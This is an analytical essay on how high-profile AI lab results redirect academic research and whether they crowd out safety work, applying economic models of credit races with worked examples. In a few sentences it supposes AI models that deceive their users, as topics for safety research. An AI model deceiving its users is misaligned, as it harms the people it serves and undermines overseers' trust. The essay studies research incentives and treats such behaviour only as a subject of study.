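# How flagship AI lab results redirect research and whether they crowd out safety work

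## The question and the terms it needs

Academics, students and independent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly pick their own problems, and many switch when a leading company publishes a striking result. In an early example, so many people turned to studying BERT, a language model Google released in October 2018, that the work became known as "BERTology". Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, told Quanta Magazine that one group discussion ended in a decision to work on BERT "because that's what's trending".

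The same pull could affect safety research, which is work on making capable AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment), understanding those systems, and keeping them under control. Safety research needs people with much the same training as the rest of machine learning, so a result that makes one topic exciting could leave fewer of them for safety. It could also bring people into safety research who had never considered it.

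### Flagship results

A flagship result is a widely noticed result from a leading AI lab that shows something can be done. The lab may keep the details secret and the result will still move people, because they now know that the attempt is not hopeless. Six examples span the years since 2012:

- AlexNet (2012), an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, showed that deep neural networks running on graphics chips could beat hand-designed methods by a wide margin.
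- AlphaGo (March 2016), from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one and showed that neural networks combined with search could master a game that many experts had thought a decade out of reach.
- GPT-3 (June 2020), from OpenAI, showed that a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor could pick up a new task from a few lines of ordinary text.
- ChatGPT (30 November 2022), also from OpenAI, showed that a single conversational program could do, for anyone, many of the tasks that language researchers had treated as separate problems.
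- DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that rewarding a model for correct final answers could teach it long step-by-step reasoning, and anyone could download the finished model.
- The AI proofs of autumn 2026 showed that AI models could settle famous open problems in mathematics.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the event as sudden, "almost violent", to many mathematicians. On 6 October the company released solutions to more than 700 other open problems (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime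 numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) likened the moment to Move 37, the AlphaGo move that startled professional Go players in 2016.

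AlexNet is the only result in this list from a university team, which built it on two consumer graphics cards. Notable models from universities have become very rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

### Who can change course, and what they lack

A flagship result can redirect anyone who has some freedom over what to study: professors, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, and independent researchers who live on grants or savings. This group is large. Stanford HAI puts AI publications at about 258,000 in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013.

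Most academic AI researchers work with little hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, for days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports a 2024 survey with the same four-GPU figure, in which 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. By comparison, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The April survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its numbers are only indicative, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Some academics get temporary access to company clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs through internships and joint projects, according to *Envisioning National Resources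 for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop.

They also lack access to the best models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while running. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that outside assessors often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Some developers do publish their weights, but the most capable models are now the least transparent.

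Transformer estimates that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. In return for lower pay, academics get the freedom to choose what they work on, and that freedom makes them open to redirection.

It is less clear how much a researcher's success depends on hardware. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and found that more computing power correlated with more citations. This correlation does not show that computing power caused the citations, and *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues against that interpretation, using papers from leading language-processing conferences. Still, the shortage of hardware limits what researchers can work on. A professor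 with four GPUs cannot build a rival to GPT-3, but can query it, write a test for it or catalogue its failures. Much of the redirected effort is therefore likely to go into work that uses or studies a lab's result, and little into independent attempts to match it.

### How one result changes many choices

A result can alter a researcher's choice by five routes, and they usually operate together.

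The simplest is news that a method works. It raises the expected return on everything that builds on the method, but it can also suddenly drive researchers out of a topic. Quanta Magazine reports that Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the dissertation topics of recent students and concluded that five years of a student's work might now take a month. Anticipation alone can also push researchers away. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had already backed away from at least two mathematical projects for fear that an AI model would solve the problem first. Nothing had yet drawn this person to another topic, so why researchers leave a topic and where they go next are separate questions.

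Labs also release tools that make the field easier to enter. A linguist with no training in neural networks could test GPT-3 by typing prompts. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that probing a model takes less technical knowledge than before, but serious experiments on it take far more computing power.

The third route is through citations and jobs. Under the priority rule, science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes first. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, thinks this rule usually spreads researchers well across problems but can fail to. A prominent result shifts the attention of readers and employers, sometimes very fast. Within days of Nazneen Rajani attending a conference in December 2022, a manager at the AI company Hugging Face, where she then worked, told her that all the remaining research staff would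 work either on building large models or on turning them into assistants like ChatGPT. In mathematics, the shift may drive people out of the field. In an informal survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of the graduate students and postdocs who answered said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the preceding couple of months. The survey had 268 respondents, nearly all of whom answered before the October release. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to weaken the whole "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, which would change the reward itself.

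Prominent results also influence funders, whose priorities in turn influence researchers. This happens within safety research too. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts, has attracted a surge of newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers close to it. In a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation for why academics joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

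Finally, a flagship result can give researchers something new to study. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University sees no way to understand language without considering what large language models are doing. This route may matter more than the others for safety, since it is hard to run experiments on how a capable assistant deceives its users before one exists. Julian Michael, who began in language processing and wrote about the early disputes over what such models understand, told Quanta Magazine, "I'm an AI alignment researcher now."

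These routes can produce herding, in which many researchers choose the same problem because others chose it or because one result made it prominent. Herding is sometimes mindless imitation, but *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) shows that it can also happen without any imitation. If all scientists have the same information and each picks the project with the highest expected value, they will crowd into the same field and leave unexplored new fields that might have proved valuable later. In Mandler's example, much of the particle physics profession had dropped quantum field theory for the fashionable "bootstrap model" by the late 1960s, while a group in the Soviet Union, out of touch with the fashion, kept working on the kind of theory that later became the standard account of the fundamental forces. Herding in AI research therefore doesn't prove that the researchers chose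 badly for themselves. The harm, if any, is that the problems they left receive less work.

### Four claims under one name

Crowding out happens when one problem draws effort away from another. Crowding in is the opposite, when a prominent result brings new effort to a problem. People who say that flagship results crowd out safety research may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

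The strongest claim is that fewer safety papers are being published than before. Showing this would require a drop in the number of safety papers in the same venues after the result, counted under one fixed definition. The definition has to stay fixed because the line between safety research and other work is blurry. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as alignment research and is now an ordinary step in making a chatbot. An outright fall is unlikely for almost any active topic because the literature has more than doubled in a decade, and safety papers at the main machine learning conferences have multiplied since 2023.

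A weaker claim is that safety's topic share, the fraction of all papers in a set that are about safety, has shrunk. Suppose a topic had 1,020 of the 102,000 AI publications in 2013, or 1%. If it doubled to 2,040 by 2024, its share of that year's 258,000 publications would be about 0.8%. Its researchers would see their topic growing even as it became a smaller part of the field. Testing this claim also requires counting safety papers, but the count must be divided by a total, and the answer can depend on which set of papers is used as the total.

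People often use "crowding out" to mean that there is less safety research than there would otherwise have been. If *S* is the amount of safety research in a given year and *S\** is the amount there would have been without the flagship result, crowding out means that *S\** is larger than *S*, and crowding in means that it is smaller. Nobody can observe *S\**, so a rise or fall in the number of safety papers doesn't show which occurred. Better evidence would come from a comparison, for instance between researchers whose topics the result affected and similar researchers whose topics it did not, or from following individuals and recording what they gave up. ChatGPT makes such comparisons difficult because it reached practically everyone in the field within weeks, leaving almost nobody for an unaffected group. The difference between *S* and *S\** is also a net figure, so it can hide departures.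 If a result draws fifty people out of safety research and brings in sixty, it has crowded in ten, even though fifty people left.

The last claim, about direction, is that safety research may be growing but on the wrong problems. Critics call one version of this streetlighting, which means working on what is easy to study instead of what most needs solving. Testing the claim requires a breakdown of safety papers by problem and a judgement of which problems matter most. The breakdown is laborious but feasible, and it can show where effort is concentrated. The judgement depends on arguments about AI risk that counting papers can't settle, and people disagree about it. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work on it, yet many safety researchers still regard it as central.

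### Neglect

Neglect means too little effort on a problem relative to its importance. It describes the level of effort, while the claims about numbers and shares of papers concern changes. If safety's share of a field rises from 1% to 3%, but the risks would justify 10%, the topic has tripled its share and is still neglected. A topic can also shrink without being neglected. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work a good deal on sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, and told Quanta Magazine that such questions have become peripheral. If language models now do the task well, the decline in research on it is little loss.

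A problem can also become more important while research on it is growing. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022. At that rate it multiplies by about 36 in three years, whereas a safety literature that doubled every year would multiply by eight. Computing capacity is a crude measure of how much there is to make safe, and a single good safety method might work on any number of machines. But inferring from rising paper counts that safety is no longer neglected means assuming that the problem has not grown, and in AI that assumption needs to be justified.

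## Theory: how credit for being first decides who joins a race

Scientists have often fought over who made a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton studied these disputes in a 1957 article because it seemed out of character for dignified, reserved people to fight so hard to keep a rival from getting the credit. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) summarises his explanation that scientists regard a discovery as the property of whoever made it first, and so see anyone else who claims it as a thief. The owner's reward is prestige, for example through a Nobel Prize, a seat in an academy or an effect named after the discoverer. Merton's account assumes that scientists share this sense of ownership. It explains the disputes but leaves open whether giving credit to whoever is first is good for science.

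The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argued that competition for credit can spread researchers over problems better than a pure love of truth would. They argued this even though rewarding whoever finishes first looks wasteful at first, since a team that finishes a week late gets very little for doing nearly the same work as the winner.

### Why selfish scientists might spread out

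Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which everyone agrees are more likely to work, or guess and build models. If each chemist picks the method most likely to work, they all use X-rays, and nobody is pursuing the alternative if X-rays fail.

Chemists who care only about winning a prize may do better. Kitcher assumes that when a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. Choosing a method is then like buying a lottery ticket, and a lottery with many ticket holders is a poor buy. Let *p*₁(*n*) be the chance that the first method succeeds with *n* people working on it, and *p*₂ the same for the second method. With *N* chemists in all, someone on the first method gains by switching when

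*p*₂(*N* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1) > *p*₁(*n*)/*n*

Suppose X-rays have a 60% chance of working and models have a 30% chance, and a handful of people working on either method is enough to give it nearly its full chance of success. A community of 90 researchers then settles at about 60 on X-rays and 30 on models. Everyone has a 1% chance of the prize, so nobody gains by switching.

The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose the same 90 chemists are choosing, but a method needs 18 people to reach its full chance of success and the first few add little. On one of the curves Kitcher uses, a lone chemist who leaves X-rays for models has about a 0.27% chance of the prize, against 0.67% for staying. Everyone therefore stays with X-rays in the selfish community, as in the high-minded one. Three chemists who moved together, however, would each have a 0.74% chance. For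 this reason, Kitcher saw some use in laboratory heads who can take their students with them to a new problem.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses a similar model to explain why science rewards only the first to succeed. Two research programmes have chances *s*₁ and *s*₂ of success, and each extra researcher raises a programme's chance by less than the one before. If the programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is *s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₁*s*₂. Under the priority rule, only the first programme to succeed earns credit. Researchers who seek credit will therefore go roughly where they are most useful, provided that society also gains little from a second success.

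When too many scientists join the stronger programme, the loss is large only if the neglected programme would have added much to the chance of success. In an example from Rubin and Schneider, the best division of 100 scientists is 70 on the stronger programme and 30 on the weaker. Under their formulas, that division has a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 91% if all 100 work on the stronger programme.

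Kitcher and Strevens also assume that scientists know how many colleagues are on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested the first assumption. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal payoffs and equal maximum chances of success, the harder of which needed more people. When everyone could see everyone else's choice, most correctly chose the harder project. When each scientist could see only about half as far, most chose the easier one. When they could see less than 7 units, compared with about 24 at full visibility, nobody chose the harder one. The simulation rewarded scientists according to how much each added to a project's chances, so it does not test the priority rule itself, but a race for priority depends on the same information. Researchers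 in a fast-moving field have trouble getting that information because papers show what colleagues were doing months ago.

Rubin and Schneider relax another assumption, that credit reaches the person who earned it. In their simulation, news of a discovery spreads through personal contacts, and people choose programmes partly by where others like them have recently received credit. The community starts with the best division of people among programmes but quickly drifts away from it. This weakens Strevens's hope that the priority rule will keep further recruits away from fashionable but oversubscribed ideas.

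### The decision to enter

These models divide a given group of people between rival ways of working. A researcher who has just read about a flagship result faces an earlier decision, which is whether to drop current work and join in at all. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model that decision. A big problem appears, everyone recognises its importance, and each scientist either enters the race or carries on as before. Five quantities matter:

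- *V* is the reward for solving the problem first. Everyone else gets nothing.
- *d* is the difficulty of the problem.
- *x* is the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the ordinary work a scientist gives up, per unit of time and of scientific capital.
- *F* is the entry cost, paid once at the start, for learning techniques, hiring people or buying equipment.
- *h* is a scientist's scientific capital, which covers ability, money, staff and contacts.

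A scientist with capital *h*ᵢ has a constant chance *h*ᵢ/*d* per unit of time of finding the solution. If the entrants have total capital *H*, they can expect the race to last *d*/*H*, and scientist *i* wins it with probability *h*ᵢ/*H*. The expected reward is therefore *Vh*ᵢ/*H*. While the race lasts, the scientist gives up ordinary work worth *h*ᵢ*x* per unit of time, which comes to *h*ᵢ*xd*/*H* on average. Subtracting this and the entry cost leaves an expected payoff of

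(*V* − *xd*) × *h*ᵢ/*H* − *F*

Now rank the scientists from most capital to least, and let *H*ᵢ be the combined capital of scientist *i* and everyone ranked above. Scientist *i* enters if the payoff is at least zero, which after dividing by *F* becomes

(*V* − *xd*)/*F* × *h*ᵢ/*H*ᵢ ≥ 1

The first factor measures how attractive the problem is and is the same for everyone. The second is the scientist's chance of beating every stronger competitor.

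Bergstrom and colleagues illustrate this with three scholars who might decode a newly found set of Stone Age symbols. Alice has capital 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The reward is 20, the difficulty 5, the opportunity cost 1 and the entry cost 4, so *V* − *xd* is 15. Alice's ratio is 3.75 and Bob's is 1.25, so both enter. Carol's is 0.79, so she stays out.

The example has a second stable outcome, in which Alice and Carol race and Bob stays out because he would lose 0.05 by joining them. Bergstrom and colleagues consider this outcome less likely because Bob would lose only that 0.05 if he joined Alice and Carol by mistake, whereas Carol would lose 0.84 if she joined Alice and Bob by mistake. Bergstrom and colleagues prove that, when scientists differ in capital, exactly one outcome passes this kind of test, and that the racers in it are always the scientists with the most capital.

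### What brings Carol in

A lab that releases its code or model weights lowers the entry cost for everyone who wants to build on the result. In the Alice, Bob and Carol example, if the entry cost *F* falls from 4 to 3, Carol's ratio rises from 0.79 to 1.05, and she enters. These figures are a new calculation from the formula of Bergstrom and colleagues, who do not vary *F* in the example.

| | Capital | Payoff with *F* = 4, Alice and Bob in | Payoff with *F* = 4, all three in | Payoff with *F* = 3, all three in |
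|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 6.00 | 3.89 | 4.89 |
| Bob | 5 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Carol | 4 | 0 (stays out) | −0.84 | 0.16 |

With Carol in the race, the expected time to a solution falls by about a fifth, from 0.33 to 0.26. Alice and Bob are worse off than before, because her entry reduces their expected rewards by more than they save on entry costs. Total entry costs rise from 8 to 9, which uses up more of the race's rewards.

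Carol would also enter if, with everything else as in the original example, the reward rose from 20 to 24, the difficulty fell from 5 to 1, or the opportunity cost fell from 1 to 0.2. A flagship result can cause all three changes at once. Public attention raises the reward, proof that a method works lowers the difficulty, and a model that makes older research topics obsolete lowers the value of what people give up. In this example, a 20% rise in the reward has the same effect as an 80% fall in the difficulty. The comparison depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that a topic can attract many researchers by becoming prestigious, without becoming easier.

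### Too many entrants or too few

Society wants something different from a race than its entrants do. It doesn't matter to the public whether Alice or Bob wins, only how soon the solution arrives and what it costs to get there. Let *B* be the value to society today of having the solution, and *r* the rate at which society discounts the future. If society bears the same costs *x* and *F* as the scientists, the condition that Bergstrom and colleagues derive for scientist *i*'s entry to be worthwhile is

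(*B* − *xd*)/*F* × *h*ᵢ/[(*H*ᵢ + *dr*)(1 + *H*ᵢ₋₁/*dr*)] ≥ 1

Here *H*ᵢ₋₁ is the capital of everyone ranked above *i*. The second factor is smaller than the scientist's own *h*ᵢ/*H*ᵢ because part of a newcomer's chance of winning comes at the expense of the other entrants, and society gains nothing from that part. This pushes towards too many entrants. But *B* may be far larger than *V*, since the credit for a solution need not reflect its usefulness, which pushes towards too few.

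The original example illustrates both cases once we assign values to *B*, the solution's worth to society, and *r*, the discount rate. Bergstrom and colleagues don't give these values for the example, but they use a discount rate of 0.5 elsewhere. At that rate, if *B* is 20, the same as the reward *V*, Alice should work on the problem alone and Bob's entry is a waste. Bob's entry becomes worthwhile when *B* reaches 75, and Carol's when it reaches about 156. Alice and Bob enter in all these cases because their decisions depend on *V*, not *B*.

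This matters when comparing safety research with other AI research. A small improvement on a popular test may bring its author a good deal of credit but be worth little to anyone else. A reliable way to detect deception by an AI model could be worth vastly more to the public than to its discoverer. If so, the theory predicts that too many researchers will work on improving test results and too few on detecting deception, even if they all respond sensibly to the rewards.

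### Publishing in stages

Most research problems take several steps to solve, and scientists usually publish intermediate results along the way. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that researchers who care only about credit will often share their results without being required to. In the model of Bergstrom and colleagues, a scientist is most likely to publish a stage immediately if the stage is valuable or easy, if competitors are numerous or strong, and if the scientist has little capital. A well-equipped lab with few serious rivals has more reason to withhold an intermediate result and get a head start on the next stage.

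Bergstrom and colleagues found that early publication can slow science down as well as speed it up. People usually expect it to help because everyone can start on the next stage together, but researchers may also take the credit for the early stages and leave. In their example, a bacterium has spread from songbirds to farmed ducks and geese. Two microbiologists, Daniela with capital 10 and Elton with capital 6, could find the mutations responsible and then work out how those mutations act. Both stages have difficulty 15, and the opportunity cost is 1. The first stage has a reward of 60 and an entry cost of 1, and the second has a reward of 30 and an entry cost of 6.

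Both enter the first stage, where Elton can expect to gain almost 16. In the second, his expected share before subtracting the entry cost is (30 − 15) × 6/16, or about 5.6. This is less than the entry cost of 6, so he leaves and Daniela continues alone. If the entry cost had been 5, Elton would have stayed. When scientists can publish only the complete solution, both work on it to the end, because Elton can't collect the first reward without finishing.

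The expected time to the complete solution is 2.44 with publication in stages and 2.31 without. It would have been 1.88 if Elton had stayed for both stages and both scientists had published as they went, so sharing slows the work here only because it lets him leave. The paper also reports that society is worse off overall with publication in stages, but recalculating from the stated parameters reverses that ranking, so only the finding of a delay is reliable. Bergstrom and colleagues cite a field experiment in computational biology by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, in which more people took part when participants did not disclose intermediate results. That fits the model, although speed depends on more than participation.

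### What the model predicts for safety problems

In the model, a flagship result in another part of AI raises the opportunity cost of working on a safety problem. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are considering a safety problem with the original numbers, and a new result doubles what they could earn elsewhere, from 1 to 2. Then *V* − *xd* falls from 15 to 10. Bob's payoff drops from 1.00 to −0.67, so he leaves, and the expected time to a solution rises by half. The new result has crowded out safety research, in the sense that there is less of it than there would otherwise have been, even though the safety problem itself hasn't changed.

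Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, and Bergstrom and colleagues assume a fixed reward for whoever finds it first. These assumptions fit a problem like finding the structure of a molecule, but they don't fit many safety problems, where researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. If researchers can't tell when a model's goals are aligned with its users' intentions, they can't credit anyone with achieving this first. A researcher who thinks there is only an even chance that credit will ever be given will value a reward of 20 at 10. With the original numbers, Bob then drops out and Alice's expected payoff is 1. If the discounted reward falls below 9, Alice drops out too.

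Alice's greater capital does not help her at that point. A scientist working alone is certain to win eventually, and one with more capital gives up more valuable work while the race lasts, so the payoff, *V* − *xd* − *F*, does not depend on capital. On these assumptions, a problem too hard for its reward attracts nobody, however gifted or well funded. If *xd* is larger than *V*, even lowering *F* to zero would not change that. Grants for computing power or training mostly lower *F*, which limits what they can do on their own.

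Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They treat research questions as points on a line, where knowing one answer helps people guess the answers to nearby questions. A discovery far from anything known has little immediate use, but it guides later researchers who fill in the gap. A patient funder may therefore want such discoveries, but must promise a reward for success to get them. If the funder only covers the researcher's costs in advance, the researcher will still prefer to spend the money on a closer question with a better return. For a safety problem that earns little early credit, this suggests that prizes or secure jobs for those who succeed would draw researchers to the problem in a way that free computing power cannot.

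When a safety problem comes in stages, the result on partial publication predicts many papers on the first stage and few on the later ones. For example, showing that a model can deceive its users is often publishable and takes modest resources. Developing a method that prevents deception, and showing that it still works on more capable models, is harder and has a less certain reward. Kitcher's critical mass makes this imbalance worse, since a student who works alone on a problem with no established methods can expect little until others join.

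Some of the predictions favour safety work. An openly released model makes safety experiments easier to start, as it does other research, and public alarm about a new system can raise the credit for making it safe. Researchers also have motives other than credit. Kitcher mentions perseverance, loyalty and political commitment among the things that may keep people on unfashionable work, and a researcher who fears what AI could do may stay with a problem long after credit alone would have led them to leave. However, the priority rule may suit safety research poorly for a separate reason. Strevens's defence of the rule depends on a second success adding little, but two independent ways of checking an AI model are worth more than one if either could fail without anyone noticing. In that case, a rule that rewards only the first gives too little credit for the second.

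### Why so many people follow an AI result

Bergstrom and colleagues consider it a robust prediction that only the scientists with the most capital will compete for a big new problem. In AI, however, follow-up research on models such as BERT clearly extends far beyond the best-equipped groups, though nobody has a good count of follow-up papers by their authors' resources.

The prediction can still hold if the entry cost is low enough. The proof shows that scientists with the most capital enter first, and the entry cost determines how far down the ranking entry goes. If all scientists have equal capital, the number who enter is (*V* − *xd*)/*F*. With the numbers from the example, that is three people at an entry cost of 4 and 1,500 at 0.01. Bergstrom and colleagues expect entry costs to fall quickly once the way forward is known, because much of the initial cost comes from preparing for several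 approaches when nobody knows which will work. A flagship result removes that uncertainty, and a model that anyone can query also removes most of the equipment cost. Differences in capital may also shrink, since a large cluster gives little advantage to someone who studies a chatbot by typing questions into it.

On this reading, a high entry cost limits the race to match a result to a few competitors, as the model predicts, while a low entry cost lets many people test and apply the result. Universities are nearly absent from the race to match results, but this is weak support for a theory about credit, because cost alone would keep them out.

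The assumption of a single winner is harder to defend. A new language model raises thousands of small questions, about its grasp of grammar, its errors in medicine or its behaviour in Swahili, and answering each one earns modest credit. A researcher who is beaten to one answer can often change the question slightly and still publish, so the loser's payoff is not zero. In the theoretical model, scientists also know the difficulty and the reward in advance and must decide at the start whether to enter, whereas AI researchers can watch the first papers come out and join later. Both differences make entry less risky than the theory implies. AI researchers also choose which of many areas to work in, given how crowded each has become, rather than whether to enter one race.

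## Theory: why too many researchers enter hot areas

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model how a fixed number of researchers spread themselves over many open problems. Each problem has a known value *z*, and the first person to solve it collects all of that value. When *m* people work on a problem, the chance that one of them solves it is *P*(*m*). More people raise this chance, but each adds less than the one before. Everyone on the problem is equally likely to win, so each can expect

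*P*(*m*)*z*/*m*

This is the average return, and researchers go wherever it is highest. As an area fills up, its average return falls, and people stop moving once every area in use offers the same average return. The best allocation for society instead equalises the marginal return, *P*′(*m*)*z*, which is the value that one more researcher adds. The marginal return is lower than the average because, as in a single race, newcomers win partly at the expense of the people already there. Similarly, each driver in traffic picks the quickest road and slows down everyone else on it.

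### Average and marginal returns

Suppose 130 researchers choose between a hot area worth 4 and a quiet area worth 1, and that in both areas *m* researchers have a *P*(*m*) = *m*/(10 + *m*) chance of solving the problem. The numbers are illustrative, but the formula has the same form as the one Hopenhayn and Squintani derive for a standard patent race. The researchers settle with 110 in the hot area and 20 in the quiet one, because each researcher's expected payoff is then 0.033 in either area. The hot problem then has a 92% chance of being solved, and the quiet one has a 67% chance.

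If 20 people moved to the quiet area, the chances would be 90% and 80%. This would be the best allocation, since the quiet area gains much more than the hot one loses. But researchers in the hot area could then expect 0.04 each and those in the quiet area only 0.02, so people would drift back.

The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of discovery, which is the percentage rise in the chance of success when the number of researchers rises by 1%. This elasticity equals the marginal return divided by the average return, so it gives the share of a newcomer's expected reward that is new value. The rest would otherwise have gone to colleagues. The elasticity is 1/3 with 20 people in the quiet area and 1/12 with 110 people in the hot area.

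If the elasticity were the same in every area, there would be no misallocation. For example, when the chance of success grows with the square root of *m*, the marginal return is half the average return in every area, so equalising average returns across areas also equalises marginal returns. Too many people enter hot areas when the elasticity falls as *m* rises. It must fall eventually, because a chance of success cannot exceed 100%, and in the standard patent race it falls from the start.

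Hopenhayn and Squintani call an area hot if its expected return per researcher, after costs, is high. An area can therefore be hot because its problems are easy or cheap to solve, as well as because they are valuable. A flagship result can create a hot area just by making many small experiments easy to run and publish, even if it makes no important problem solvable.

### The value of leaving a problem open

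The misallocation gets worse when researchers can return to a problem later. In an example from Hopenhayn and Squintani, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period a problem has a 3/8 chance of being solved if one researcher works on it and a 1/2 chance if both do. In the second period, both work on the most valuable problem still open.

If both start on the valuable problem, they have a 1/2 chance of gaining 3 in the first period. If they split up, they have a 3/8 chance of gaining 3 and a 3/8 chance of gaining 1. The first period is worth 1.50 either way. But splitting up makes the second period worth about 1.05 instead of 1.00, because the valuable problem is still open with probability 5/8 instead of 1/2. The total is therefore about 2.55 if they split up and 2.50 if they don't.

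But the two researchers won't work on separate problems. The one on the lesser problem can expect about 0.90 over the two periods, and would get 1.25 by joining the colleague on the better one. The switch would gain the first researcher 0.35 and lose the colleague 0.40.

An unsolved problem has what economists call option value, because someone can still solve it later. This option is worth more to society when the problem is valuable, so society has less reason to hurry. An individual researcher mostly ignores this because someone else will probably get the later reward. The share of the benefit that each researcher considers falls from half when there are two researchers to almost none when there are thousands.

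For crowding to be wasteful in this example, the second researcher must also mostly repeat what the first is doing. If their attempts succeeded or failed independently, their joint chance on one problem would be 61% rather than 50%, and starting together on the valuable problem would be the better plan, with a total of 2.91 against 2.79. Heavy duplication is plausible when dozens of groups run similar tests on the same new language model, but less so when they try different approaches.

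The option value of leaving a problem for later also depends on the solution being worth as much then, which may not be true for some safety problems. A method for controlling a very capable AI model is worth most if it exists before the model does, so society has less to gain by waiting.

### How large the losses are

Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate the loss when researchers choose a problem once and never switch. They assume that the values of problems follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few problems are worth far more than the rest. The best allocation is then worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one, and only 1.5% more in the example with 130 researchers.

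The figure can exceed 20% in some cases. Suppose 100 researchers choose between problems worth 8 and 5, and each of the first 50 people on a problem adds two percentage points to its chance of success, while any others add nothing. Eighty will choose the first problem and 20 the second, for a total value of 10. An even split would give 13, or 30% more.

The losses are potentially much larger when new problems keep arriving and researchers pay a cost *c* each time they move to one. If *z*₀ is the value of the least valuable problem that anyone works on, competition puts (*z* − *z*₀)/*c* researchers on a problem of value *z*. For example, if a problem is worth 10 more than *z*₀ and moving costs 2, five people will work on it. When one of them solves it, all five must move, at a total cost of 10, which cancels the problem's entire advantage over the least valuable one. If moving costs only 0.1,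 a hundred people will join and the total is still 10.

Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculated this loss from published estimates of patent values. Competition achieved about 28% of the best possible value at one moving cost, and about 17% as that cost approached zero.

These two figures are much less certain than the direction of the effect. In this version of the model, researchers solve the same flow of problems under either allocation, so the entire loss is moving costs. In a related version with a fixed set of problems, competition is efficient if moving is free, so the result for very small moving costs depends on huge crowds each incurring a tiny one. AI researchers who lose a race also keep skills that will help with the next problem, but the model treats the effort of learning them as lost.

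The underlying cause is that nobody owns an open problem. An owner would limit how many people worked on it, as a toll can limit traffic on a road. Patents do not help because they give rights over solutions rather than problems, and scientific credit is likewise given for solutions. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that academic careers may worsen the crowding by pushing researchers to compete for a few high-profile breakthroughs.

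### Easy problems and distant ones

A crowd may also form around the wrong problem. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy projects even when harder ones would be more valuable, and that they take on some difficult inventions because they can keep a larger share of the value. In their model, researchers can switch problems at no cost and do not duplicate one another's efforts, so crowding does no harm in itself and it is best for everyone to work on one problem at a time.

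Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give an example with a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6. Each loses half its value once the other exists, because a vaccinated population needs less treatment and a treatable disease makes vaccination less urgent. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 13 (10 + 3), and inventing the treatment first gives 11 (6 + 5). But if the treatment is sufficiently quicker to develop, a firm with many rivals does better by racing for it. The incentive to do so grows with the number of rivals, because a firm that takes longer will probably lose to one of them. A higher reward for the whole field can therefore bring in more firms and also turn them towards less valuable work.

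Something similar could happen in safety research. A filter that catches most of a model's harmful outputs is quicker to build than a way of training the model not to produce them. Once the filter exists, researchers get less credit for developing the training method, even if it would be more reliable.

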